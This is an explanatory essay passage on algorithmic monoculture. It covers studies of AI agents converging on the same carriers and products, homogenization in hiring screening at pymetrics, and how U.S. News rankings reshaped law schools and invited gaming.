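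AI agents running on the same model can converge on one option even when they have different priorities. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated freight markets in which 50 agents with different priorities, such as cost or reliability, each chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. In one market, 34 to 38 of the 50 agents running on an OpenAI model chose the same carrier on the first day. Agents running on models from Anthropic and Google also chose that carrier more often than any other. It was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers, so each choice was sensible on its own. In other markets, as few as 14 of the 50 agents chose the most popular carrier.

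The crowding then eased, because full carriers turned loads away and raised their prices. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12% within the month. But average prices rose from 0.53 to 0.96, and the shippers' surplus (what the service was worth to them minus what they paid) fell by half. Mixing models from the three developers made no clear difference, presumably because the models had the same favourite. Showing the agents each carrier's remaining capacity cut the top three carriers' share of first choices from 46% to 29% and roughly doubled the surplus.

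Without such information, more capable agents would not necessarily avoid the crowd. In a classic puzzle, people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't too full. If they all reason the same way, they all go or all stay home. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) tested language models on this kind of problem and found that the models coordinated no better than people or simple rules.

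### When there is room for everyone

Non-rival choices do not cause congestion. If an assistant sends 80 of 100 people to one of two equally good films on a streaming service, all 80 can watch it, and no seats sit empty for the other. Besbes and colleagues found that without limits on supply, a quality ranking raises average welfare, especially when people have similar tastes.

A shared recommendation may still stop people from learning which option is best. Suppose everyone goes to whichever of two restaurants has the better record. If the better restaurant has an unlucky first week, everyone goes to the other, and nobody discovers the mistake. If they used several assistants with separate records, at least one might keep sending people to the better restaurant. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely than a single group to produce evidence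 of which option is better. They consider this perhaps the most convincing objection to monoculture.

They also give reasons why the problem may be mild in practice. Large platforms show some options they are less certain about in order to learn about them. People who have unusual tastes or ignore recommendations provide evidence for everyone else. When one person's choice makes an option unavailable to others, some people have to try less popular ones. Even then, separate rankings led to better choices in Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations.

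### When there is no correct ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan, like Peng and Garg, assume that every candidate has a true value, which rankings can get wrong. Their accuracy results apply to assistants when the shared mistake is about a fact. If many assistants overstate a college's graduation rate, students who consult separate sources are more likely to catch the error.

A difference in weights is not an error of this kind. In the earlier example of two job offers, people who weight professional growth slightly differently take different jobs, and none has made a mistake. Consulting 25 assistants and averaging their weights would not bring anyone closer to the true weight, because there isn't one.

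An assistant can still be wrong about what a particular user wants, and no single default weighting can be right for everyone. Peng and Garg suggest that a shared algorithm would probably do more harm if employers wanted different things, because it would give less weight to strengths that matter only to some of them. Similarly, one assistant advising every student would give less weight to a college's excellent programme if it served only a few unusual students.

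The guarantee that at least half of the value is kept does not apply here either, because it requires options to be worth the same to everyone and rankings to be right more often than wrong. For a user who cares almost entirely about family, an assistant that favours growth may put the two jobs in the wrong order every time. Unlike the firms in these models, which cannot know a candidate's true value before hiring, she can compare the recommendation with what she already knows about her own priorities.

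## What has been measured when one system serves many deciders

Theory shows that deciders who share a system could all reject the same people, but not how often this happens. Researchers have looked for this pattern in benchmark data, in the records of a company that screens job applicants, and in experiments where AI models choose between products or suppliers.

### Counting the people whom everyone rejects

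A few unlucky people would fail everywhere even if every decider judged independently. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, allowed for this by dividing the observed rate by the rate that independence predicts:

homogenization ratio = share of people whom every system rejects / product of the systems' rejection rates

Suppose three systems each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, we would expect all three to reject the same 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of applicants. If all three actually reject the same 4%, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 5. A ratio of 1 matches chance, and a ratio below 1 means the systems tend to reject different people.

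The highest possible ratio depends on how strict the systems are. If three identical systems all reject the same 20% of applicants, the ratio is 25. If each system rejects half of all applicants, the ratio cannot exceed 4. A ratio of 4 could mean complete overlap between strict systems or modest overlap between lenient ones, so interpreting it requires knowing the rejection rates.

### Shared data and shared models

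Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether systems built from the same components fail the same people. They defined a failure as a wrong prediction, not a rejection. In one experiment, they used US census survey data on 3.6 million people to train three models, one each for predicting employment, income and health insurance. In one version, all three models learned from the same people's records. In the other, each model learned from a different random sample of the survey.

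Across this dataset and two others, models that shared records generally failed the same people more often. There were exceptions, partly because every model failed so few of the same people that the counts were unstable. In the clearest case, sharing records barely changed the models' error rates, so checking only accuracy would have missed the effect. Checking only racial groups would also have missed most of it, because in the census data the ratios for groups stayed near 1 while the ratios for individuals were higher.

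The results for foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, were less consistent. When the task was to detect earrings or necklaces in photos of celebrities, models trained from scratch on those photos had more failures in common than models built on CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and text from the web. The researchers had expected systems built on the same foundation model to fail alike. They suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned the quirks of one photo collection.

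For both images and text, systems that left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer had more similar failures than systems that retrained the whole model. If the same holds for assistants, separate preference training could still make two assistants with the same base model considerably different, though assistants with different base models could also make the same mistakes because they learned from the same text.

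*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (Toups et al., 2023) studied commercial systems that process text, speech and images, and found that for some people, every system compared gave the wrong result. When one system improved, the change mostly helped people whom another system already handled correctly, so the number of people whom every system got wrong rarely fell.

### How much agreement to expect

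Some recordings are so noisy that even systems with nothing in common would all fail on them. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that accounting for this can reverse a study's conclusion.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would fail on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Both models then fail on 0.25% of the easy questions and 30.25% of the hard ones, or about 15% overall. The homogenization ratio is 1.7, even though the models' mistakes are unrelated among questions of the same difficulty.

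Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The models agreed far more than expected when the baseline accounted only for each model's accuracy. When the researchers added an estimate of each question's difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

This does not prove that the models were independent, because the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard. The researchers demonstrated this by analysing only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common. The excess agreement shrank to noise, then reappeared as they added models from other developers. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

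They advise deciding on theoretical grounds which kinds of agreement should not count as monoculture, then checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable baselines. In a second collection of 451 mostly open models, they concluded that some monoculture was real because the models clustered by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at. They could not tell whether the first collection also had real monoculture.

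Similar care is needed with advice, since even assistants with very different weights will all recommend an option that is better on every count.

### Three million applicants and one vendor

The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people made 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

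Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications score too low to be recommended.

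Most employers have their own model, although 42 models served more than one employer. The employers share the same pymetrics games, which applicants can take only once every 330 days. Pymetrics reuses the results for any other position they apply to in that time. Each model in effect weights the same results differently, so one bad session can count against an applicant for most of a year.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of failing, about 3% would have received none. Among people who applied to ten, 4% received none, compared with about 0.02% under the same calculation. These predictions are rough because some positions reject more people than others. The researchers' baseline used each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share of people with no recommendation exceeded that baseline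 for every number of applications.

The 4% figure is about 21 people out of the 522 who applied exactly ten times. Some 84% of applicants applied only once. People who find a job usually stop applying, so the ten-application group may contain unusually many people whom employers keep turning down. That could raise the rate even if the employers had nothing in common.

A simulation avoids this problem. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and obtained results for 939 of them. The least successful of the 939 would still have received 52 recommendations, about 11% of the possible total.

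Nobody applies for every job, however. To make the simulation more realistic, the researchers limited each person to models that had something in common with their real applications. If any applicant had been screened by both model A and model B, then someone who had applied through A could also apply through B. This gave each person 145 models on average. When the researchers drew at random from these, the share of people rejected by every model fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, compared with 10 under independence. (Since 0.1% of 939 is about one person, the figure of 25 is approximate.)

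The risk also varies from person to person, which an average doesn't show. The person with 52 recommendations would have about a 33% chance of getting none from ten models picked at random, and still about a 6% chance with 25 models.

The study also found racial disparities that don't show up in the overall figures. US regulators generally look more closely when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants, which passes this test. But about 11% of positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5% of positions failed, and those positions received 15% of Asian applicants' applications. These disparities arose even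 though pymetrics tries to remove them from each model.

### Whether the shared vendor was the cause

For a comparison without a common vendor, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejection by every company was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive to centralised screening.

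The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and recruiters working independently would still tend to reject the weakest ones. Weak applicants therefore pose the same problem here as hard questions did earlier. As the researchers acknowledge, the pymetrics data include no separate measure of applicant quality, so there is no way to tell from the data how much of the overlap human recruiters would also have produced.

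Reusing game results across employers is still a plausible reason that some applicants fail everywhere, because two models that rely on the same unlucky session will tend to make the same mistake. An experiment could measure this by letting some applicants replay the games for each employer. If fewer of them then failed everywhere, the reuse would be part of the cause.

The records also show recommendations, not hires. An employer could interview someone whom pymetrics did not recommend, though the researchers think this is unlikely when each position attracts about 2,400 applications. A recommendation only gets an applicant considered. The findings may not extend to vendors that screen résumés instead of using games. They are still relevant to Creel's concern about people whose applications no human ever reads. They suggest that this group is larger than chance would produce, but that it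 would shrink considerably if people applied more widely.

### When AI models name a city or a colour

Assistants that recommend colleges or products are deciders too. The simplest way to test whether they decide alike is to ask them a question with no right answer. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 Americans to name things such as a city, a colour and a month. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others were told they would be rewarded for matching another participant or for differing from one.

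The researchers measured the agreement rate, which is the chance that two independent answers are the same. If a model names Paris 70% of the time and Tokyo 30%, its agreement rate with a copy of itself is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

| Average agreement rate | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
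| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

With no incentive either way, two different models agreed more than twice as often as two people. Differences in accuracy cannot explain this, because nearly any answer was correct. But the human participants all lived in the US, and another group might have agreed more or less. The prompts also differed slightly. When the researchers told the models to think thoroughly even with no incentive, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%, still far above the human figure.

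In this experiment, agreement between copies fell by more than half when they were rewarded for differing, so Ezaki and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as evidence that models stay similar even then. Agreement also varied widely between models. When they were supposed to differ, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time, while two copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93%.

When Ballestero and colleagues asked the models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, agreement between copies dropped to 12%. The models could vary their answers but mostly did so only when given a method. Giving them the ages, jobs and backgrounds of real participants also made their answers more varied, though people were still better at differing from each other.

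These were laboratory games in which little depended on the answer. They are informative about default weightings because the model's own tendencies determine its answer when nothing in the question favours one. They are less informative about the advice a model would give a student who has described her grades, budget and interests, since those details give it reasons to answer differently.

### What AI agents buy

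In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each choose one of eight similar products, in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. The prompt said the shopper had no particular requirements and asked for something that would suit a typical person, so the weight given to each product attribute came entirely from the model. All three models have since been superseded.

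Purchases were sometimes concentrated on a few products, and some staplers never sold. But the most-chosen product often differed between models. Claude chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models each chose it about 25% of the time. If shoppers were split equally between the three models, that watch would get about 32% of sales, so competition between assistants would reduce its lead without removing it. The study did not include human shoppers, who might also have favoured that watch.

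The models agreed on what counts as good. All three preferred lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, but they traded these off at different rates. Allouah and colleagues used the same kind of choice model as the hotel experiment, except that price entered as a logarithm. The price rise that exactly cancels out an extra 0.1 stars is then

price multiplier = e^(0.1 × rating coefficient / size of price coefficient)

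For GPT-4.1 the coefficients were 8.300 and 1.612, giving a multiplier of 1.67. A product rated 4.6 instead of 4.5 could therefore cost 67% more and be just as likely to sell. The same calculation gives 35% for Claude and 28% for Gemini. A difference of a tenth of a star is usually weak evidence of quality, so all three figures look high for a typical shopper.

The models also responded to a product's position on the page, which has nothing to do with the product itself. Moving an item from the bottom right corner to one of the middle columns of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to buy it. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column instead. Because the experiment shuffled the products each time, these position biases spread purchases across products. In a real store that shows every agent the same page, they would concentrate purchases on the products in the favoured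 positions.

Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced its effect. Telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and reduced the influence of the store's "Overall Pick" badge, but position still had some effect.

Updating a model sometimes changed which products it favoured. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially between products, and the model went from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top row. This counts against entrenchment, at least for products, because a seller favoured by one version may lose its advantage a few months later. A single update can also shift many purchases at once, with no change in the products or in what shoppers want.

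Small changes in wording also affected which products the models bought. The researchers had an AI model rewrite the description of one product in each category, without inventing any features. The rewritten product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one phone case gained almost 24 points. Only one seller at a time had a rewritten description, and the gains might largely cancel out if every seller had one.

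### Whether agreement lasts in a working market

In the freight market simulated by Ezaki and colleagues, unlike in the mock store, supply ran out and prices rose, so the initial crowding around one carrier eased. On the first day, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on average. By the end of the month, their share of recent choices had settled at 42%, still more than twice the 18% that random choice would produce.

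Some simulated markets dispersed much less than others, with the final share of the top three ranging from about a third to more than two thirds across the larger set of runs. In one of the most concentrated markets, a single carrier still received 58 to 68% of first choices from agents that prioritised reliability, capacity or specialist service, but none from agents that prioritised cost. The agents' instructions thus limited how widely one favourite was chosen, even in a market where it kept its lead.

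Demand spread out across carriers mainly because of capacity limits. When the researchers made prices adjust only a fifth as quickly, the carrier that was most popular on the first day lost its lead more slowly but ended up with about the same share, because full carriers still had to turn loads away. Prices mainly determined how quickly demand spread out and how much shippers paid in the meantime.

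Turning loads away also gave unknown carriers a chance. One carrier with a true reliability of 0.90 started with a rating of 0.25, based on four early reviews. It carried 81 loads over the month and finished at 0.84. This supports Hedden and Raghavan's argument that limited places push people to try less popular options and so reveal which ones are good.

Better ratings had no detectable effect on concentration. Results were similar whether the agents saw live customer ratings, ratings frozen at their starting values, or each carrier's true reliability. But by design, unreliable carriers never failed to deliver, so the agents had little to lose by ignoring ratings. Ten runs of each version were also too few to detect differences smaller than about 10 percentage points.

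The number of carriers that each agent could see mattered more. Agents running on an OpenAI model gave the top three carriers 26 to 31% of choices when they saw ten or fewer, and 43% when they saw all 20. The share reached 51% for a Google model but never exceeded 31% for an Anthropic model. Most of the increase came from how the platform made the lists. It drew a random list for each load, so many agents with short lists never saw the favourite. An assistant that draws up its own short list of colleges could instead concentrate choices, because it may give everyone the same few names.

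This was a laboratory market with 50 buyers that all used nearly the same prompt, and the researchers regard the agreement on the first day as a worst case. Real companies would write their own instructions and connect their agents to different data. But the market recovered only because the same buyers chose again every day and could react to the previous day's prices and refusals. Most students choose a college once, within the same few months as everyone else, so if too many favour the same college, they have much less time to spread out.

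## How law school rankings changed the schools

A ranking affects the institutions it compares as well as the people who read it. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent years recording how rankings changed the way law schools chose students, gave out scholarships and assigned work to staff. They call this reactivity, the tendency of people and institutions to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. When many institutions change to fit one weighting, options change even for applicants who have never seen the ranking.

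### Who the researchers spoke to

Espeland and Sauder's best-known article, *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), draws on 136 interviews with people at 70 of about 190 accredited American law schools. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007), a longer account written for the Law School Admission Council, counts 140 interviews. The participants included 37 current or former deans, 45 other administrators and 30 faculty members. Half of the interviews took place at seven "focus" schools that differed in rank, location and mission, where the researchers could compare a dean's account with those of the admissions office and the faculty. They also analysed application figures and spoke briefly to about 90 prospective students.

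The book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) drew on information from more than 200 people, including applicants and employers, according to *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education*, a review in Academe.

Law schools are an unusually clear case. From its 1992 edition, U.S. News gave every accredited law school an exact rank or a tier, while in other professional fields it ranked only the top 25 or 50 schools. No rival law school ranking had comparable influence, whereas business schools had several rankings to point to.

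### Turning unlike schools into one number

Espeland and Sauder explain reactivity through two mechanisms. One is commensuration, turning different qualities into numbers on a common scale. A school that trains public defenders for poor districts and a school that trains corporate lawyers do different jobs. Once each has an overall score, a reader can say one ranks 14 places above the other without knowing what either does.

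Commensuration, or putting different qualities on one scale, makes a ranking convenient by discarding information. It also ties every school's standing to every other school's. A school can improve its teaching and still fall because schools ranked near it improved their scores faster. Before the rankings, the main public distinction was whether the American Bar Association had accredited a school, and dozens of schools could plausibly call themselves elite. A single scale always has a bottom half, so the rankings created "bad law schools" where none had existed, as Sauder and Espeland put it. Applicants on internet forums quickly picked up the idea and referred to such schools by an abbreviation for "third-tier toilet".

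The rankings also put schools at a disadvantage for being different. If a school admits students with low test scores because it wants to open the profession to them, the formula counts the low scores but not the purpose. Several administrators complained about this, and one said that U.S. News applied the same template to every school.

### Four ways a rank can come true

The other mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a belief and their actions make it true. A nearly random difference in rank between two similar schools may lead to a real difference between them. Espeland and Sauder describe four ways this happens.

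**Outside audiences react to tiny differences in rank.** In one of their examples, two elite schools often admitted the same students, and those students reversed their preference when the schools swapped places in the ranking. Within the top tier, which then contained 50 schools, Sauder and Espeland found that a rise of one place brought about 19 more applications and increased the proportion of admitted students who enrolled by 0.2%. Where strong applicants applied also predicted a school's later rank, so a change in rank could reinforce itself. Sauder and Lancaster reached the same conclusion in *Do Rankings Matter?*, using data from 1996 to 2003, though they say rankings are self-fulfilling only for some schools. Frye and Ryan's near-zero correlations come from later years, so this effect may have weakened since.

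**Past ranks shape later reputation surveys.** U.S. News asked academics and practising lawyers to rate about 185 law schools from 1 to 5. Nobody knows that many schools well, and an easy way to rate an unfamiliar one is to remember where it ranked last year. In *The Interplay Between Law School Rankings, Reputations, and Resource Allocation*, Stake argued that the surveys were unreliable measures of quality because the rankings influenced the answers. Stake and Alexeev, who call this effect an echo, later found that past rankings significantly affected the ratings given by both academics and lawyers, particularly for lower-ranked schools.

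**Universities budget by rank.** One dean described trustees asking why they should give more money to a law school that was falling in the rankings. If they withhold it, the school has less to spend on faculty and students and is likely to fall further. Another administrator's new university president announced that he would judge his deans partly by rankings.

**Schools change themselves to fit the ranking formula.** Espeland and Sauder describe a school that had to weigh higher test scores against its mission of widening access to the profession. If it chose the scores, it would rise in the ranking by becoming more like the schools above it, and the applicants it used to serve would have one fewer school to choose from. This route comes closest to entrenchment because even later applicants who ignore the ranking have to choose among the schools it has changed.

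### How long an echo lasts

Stake and Alexeev show that echoes give a ranking inertia, and a simplified version of their argument puts rough limits on it. Suppose that a share w of the score comes from components that merely repeat last year's overall score, and that the rest comes from independent facts:

this year's score = w × last year's score + (1 − w) × independent facts

For example, a school might score 60 on everything for years, make a special effort that lifts its independent facts to 70 for one year, and then return to normal. If w is 0.4, its score that year is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70, or 66. The following year it is 0.4 × 66 + 0.6 × 60, or 62.4, even though the school is no better than it was before the effort. The year after that it is about 61. Each year the school keeps a fraction w of the previous year's gain.

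| Components that echo | Combined weight (w) | Gain left after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation, older formula | 40% | 6% |
| Reputation and selectivity, older formula | 65% | 27% |
| Reputation and selectivity, newer formula | 35% | 4% |

These figures exaggerate the effect, because Stake and Alexeev found no component that was a complete echo. An echo of this kind still delays a school's return to its underlying level, but doesn't prevent it. An accidental lead would last forever only if the ranking were made entirely of echoes. The newer formula should also be less prone to echoes than the older one, because it puts most of its weight on jobs and bar passage, and Stake and Alexeev found no sign that past rankings influenced bar passage.

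When survey answers echo a ranking, they also make it look better informed than it is. Stake and Alexeev imagine a magazine that gives 90% of the weight to three reputation surveys and 10% to job placement. At first the surveys contain the separate judgements of thousands of people. If the ranking becomes so influential that they all repeat it, the only new information is the 10% on placement. Readers would still see four measures, and would probably trust the result more than a ranking that used placement alone.

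### Where the money and the work went

Administrators most often told Sauder and Espeland about changes in spending on marketing and merit scholarships. To raise their reputation scores, schools sent brochures to the people who filled in the survey, and the mailings peaked just before it went out. One dean found that a modest magazine cost more than $100,000 a year and occupied one employee full time. Several people said they threw away other schools' brochures unread but kept sending their own because they were afraid to stop. One dean blamed a fall into the fourth tier on not having sent any.

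Merit scholarships were a more effective way to spend money on raising a school's rank. Scores on the LSAT, the admission test, officially counted for 12.5% of the result. But a 1998 study by Klein and Hamilton, which Sauder and Espeland cite, found that differences in schools' median LSAT scores could account for 90% of the differences in overall rank. Schools also had more control over the median than over their reputation, because they could offer scholarships to applicants with high scores. Admissions staff described taking this money from students who needed it. Four admissions deans at a recruitment fair agreed that merit awards had almost entirely replaced need-based ones.

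Their accounts fit the trend in test scores. Stake calculated that over seven years the LSAT score at the 25th percentile of a school's entering class rose by an average of 0.47 points a year, and the score at the 75th percentile by 0.22. Schools had more influence over the lower figure because most already admitted nearly everyone who scored above their 75th percentile. Stake acknowledges that a growing applicant pool could also have raised both scores.

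Because applicants from less traditional backgrounds tend to score lower on the LSAT, administrators felt they had to choose between their school's rank and a diverse class. Higher Ed Dive, summarising the 2016 book, reported that the emphasis on the LSAT reduced Black and Latino enrolment and directed more aid to wealthier white and Asian applicants. An effect in this direction is plausible, but none of these studies measured how many students lost a place or a scholarship this way.

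Stake compares the ranking to a command economy. Without it, about 180 admissions committees would each decide how much weight to give a test score relative to, say, military service or having run a business. If they all defer to the same formula, an applicant with a mediocre score and an unusual career faces the same objection at every school. The committees still read files separately, so this is a weaker monoculture than a shared algorithm would create, but it arose without common software.

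The rankings also changed staff's jobs. Admissions directors lost discretion over the last places in a class, which they increasingly filled based on applicants' statistics. Careers staff had to find out what every graduate was doing nine months after leaving, because U.S. News counted them then. Every dean Sauder and Espeland interviewed who had been hired in the previous three years said that the school's ranking had come up in the job interview. In an interview from the 2016 book that Academe quotes, a careers director at a first-tier school had just lost her job because the dean blamed her for the school's fall from 36th to 38th.

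### Why schools could not shield themselves

Organisations often satisfy an outside demand on paper without changing what they do. A university might set up a committee and publish a policy but leave its teaching as it was. Sociologists call this decoupling. Most law deans had good reason to try it. In 2005, 173 of 181 deans signed a public letter condemning the rankings.

In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland explain why token compliance did not shield law schools from the rankings. They borrow the idea of discipline from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who described how constant observation against a standard leads people to police themselves. A government inspector reads a school's paperwork during a visit and then leaves, but applicants, alumni and trustees can check its rank at any time, and setting up a committee for show does not change that rank. Rankings also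 define what is normal, so a school that falls short has to explain itself even if it never accepted the standard.

People inside the schools came to care about the rankings too. Sauder and Espeland describe anxiety about falling and also the allure of rising, which led deans who despised the rankings to advertise a good result. In their earlier interviews, one dean admitted that he closed his eyes before looking through the fourth tier because he dreaded finding his school there. Another said that as a faculty member he had wanted to disregard the rankings completely, but as dean he had to think about them. A school cannot easily keep rankings from affecting its core activities when its own students and faculty see a fall as a judgement on themselves.

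In the early years, law schools that withheld data ranked lower than if they had complied, because U.S. News estimated the missing figures, almost always conservatively. Dental schools, by contrast, organised a joint boycott, and U.S. News did not rank them.

The rankings put the most pressure on schools at the edge of a tier and those competing nationally, and less on a school with few rivals in its state. One dean told entering students that he was proud to be in the bottom quartile, because the school took chances on people and its graduates went into public service. He said he would be nervous if the school ever rose in the rankings. His school evidently had the support to resist the pressure, but many others did not.

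### The withdrawals of 2022 and 2023

In November 2022, Yale and Harvard began a boycott of the U.S. News rankings that more than 60 law schools eventually joined. Above the Law's *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* (2024) dismisses Yale's complaint about public-interest work as disingenuous. According to the article, U.S. News had been adjusting its method to make schools change rank more often, which made each year's release more exciting and annoyed the schools that had been comfortable.

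Despite the boycott, U.S. News told deans in a January 2023 letter that it would still rank every school, using figures that the American Bar Association already required schools to publish. But the boycott added to the pressure for a new formula, and so helped change what the ranking rewarded.

The new weights produced large changes in rank. In *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings*, Tobin (2024) points out that a statistical change made schools much better or much worse overnight in U.S. News's assessment. Frye and Ryan also describe schools moving up and down after changes in method. In 2026 Yale lost first place to Stanford.

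This episode partly supports the fear of entrenchment and partly counts against it. One ranking stayed dominant even though the country's most prestigious schools openly opposed it. But its weighting changed, and a school that had spent twenty years buying higher test scores found that they counted for much less. If Espeland and Sauder's account is right, schools should now be moving money from merit scholarships to careers offices and bar preparation. This is a good test of the account, because researchers can compare spending before and after the date the weighting changed.

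### Other explanations for the same changes

Interviews can reveal how a pressure works, because a dean can explain why she moved money from one budget to another, but they are a poor way to measure how large the effect was. Sauder and Espeland also chose people for variety rather than at random, then asked them to suggest others with interesting opinions about rankings, which probably favoured people with strong opinions. They sought out supporters of the rankings as well, but these made up less than 5% of the administrators they interviewed.

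Administrators may also blame rankings for decisions they would have made anyway. Schools compete for students with or without U.S. News, and a brochure can help recruit applicants or please donors. Some respondents thought marketing was worthwhile for those reasons. The LSAT mattered in admissions long before 1990.

Of the 25 schools in the first U.S. News list in 1987, 24 were still in the top 25 in 2003. This stability isn't necessarily a self-fulfilling prophecy, because research by Schmalbeck, which Sauder and Espeland cite, found that opinion about which schools were elite had been surprisingly consistent for about 30 years, starting well before the magazine's list. The rankings probably did more to change how schools behaved within the hierarchy than to determine which schools led it.

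What people report also does not always match what they do. In a 2004 survey of 221 law firm representatives, 72% said rankings had affected or changed their view of law schools. Yet Stake and Alexeev found no response to the rankings in graduates' salaries and employment rates. A recruiter may think a little less of a school that has dropped in the rankings and still hire the same number of its graduates.

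Some of the changes were good for students. One dean said that rankings had forced schools to place their graduates well, because a dean could no longer promote a programme without a number to back it. Some critics conceded that they should have been asking all along how many graduates found work or passed the bar exam. Reactivity is harmful only insofar as the weighting is wrong or the measure is poor. If a school responds to a weight on employment by running a better careers office, it has improved for students who want to work as lawyers.

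### What assistants share with rankings, and what they lack

AI assistants are gaining the kind of reach that made the law school rankings influential. Almost half of the high school students in EAB's survey had used AI to research colleges. If that share grows, colleges that assistants leave out of their answers will lose applicants, and their managers will have a reason to respond. An assistant that has to name one school also magnifies small differences even more than a ranking does, because it may not mention a close second.

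But an assistant doesn't publish a score. Much of the pressure on deans came from alumni, trustees and presidents who had all seen the same number. Private conversations with an assistant don't produce a public fall from 36th to 38th that could get a careers director fired. The effects on morale and internal budgets should therefore be weaker, though they could return if a company began sampling assistants' answers and selling colleges a league table of how often each college appears. The lack of a public score also makes opposition harder, because colleges have no common list to condemn in a joint letter and no survey to refuse to fill in.

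AI assistants also have no published formula. Law schools could work out what another point on their median LSAT score was worth. A college that wants an assistant to recommend it has to guess the weights, and they may change in the next version of the model, so rebuilding an admissions policy around them is riskier. That uncertainty might even lead colleges to improve generally instead of chasing one figure, which Stake and Alexeev expect when a ranking uses many independent factors. But that depends on the assistant using many factors. In the shopping experiment by Cherep and colleagues, most models relied heavily on customer ratings, which sellers could discover without a published formula.

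Rankings came out on a known date each year, when newspapers called deans and faculties met to discuss what had gone wrong. AI assistants answer questions all year and change whenever developers update them. With no annual release to prepare for, colleges would have fewer crises and less reason to rush changes. They might also lose applicants for years before anyone connected the loss with an assistant's advice. Researchers would have the same difficulty, because much of the best evidence on rankings comes from comparing applications before and after a dated edition.

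Personalisation could matter more than any of these differences. The school that took chances on students did badly on a single scale, but it was a good choice for those students. An assistant that asked about their grades, money and plans could recommend it to them, and the school would then gain applicants by keeping its mission. If the assistant gives everyone its default answer, such a school is in much the same position as it was under U.S. News, except that it has no published rank to dispute.

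## How institutions and sellers game a known weighting

Law schools that moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores were responding to a formula they could read. People can respond to a known weighting by making real improvements, shifting effort to whatever the formula counts, or committing fraud. Gaming means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure, so it includes all fraud and some of the shifted effort.

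Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, borrow a similar distinction from Daniel Koretz's work on school tests. Supporters of testing hope teachers will work harder, teach more and teach more effectively, but teachers can also move lesson time to the tested topics, coach pupils in the test's format, or cheat.

### Improvement and shifted effort

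Robert Morse, the chief data strategist at U.S. News, told law school officials in 2015 that rankings had brought real improvements. According to Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Disclosing Less Due To Gaming*, he gave the rankings part of the credit for the American Bar Association's standards on how schools report graduates' jobs. Morse had an interest in saying so, but better job figures do help applicants, including those who ignore rankings.

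Careers directors told Espeland and Sauder that they did what they could to raise their placement figures, even if that meant getting graduates into jobs that suited them poorly, Higher Ed Dive reported. A formula that counts jobs gives a school as much credit for a poor match as for a good one.

From its 2016 edition, U.S. News gave less credit for jobs that a law school funded itself, even if they were full-time and lasted at least a year. This made it harder for a school to raise its employment rate by hiring its own graduates, but it also penalised the public-interest fellowships at issue in Yale's complaint. A ranker that knows only that a job is full-time, lasts a year and is funded by the school cannot tell a valuable fellowship from a job created to improve the statistics, so any single weight will be wrong for one of them.

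### False data at Columbia and Temple

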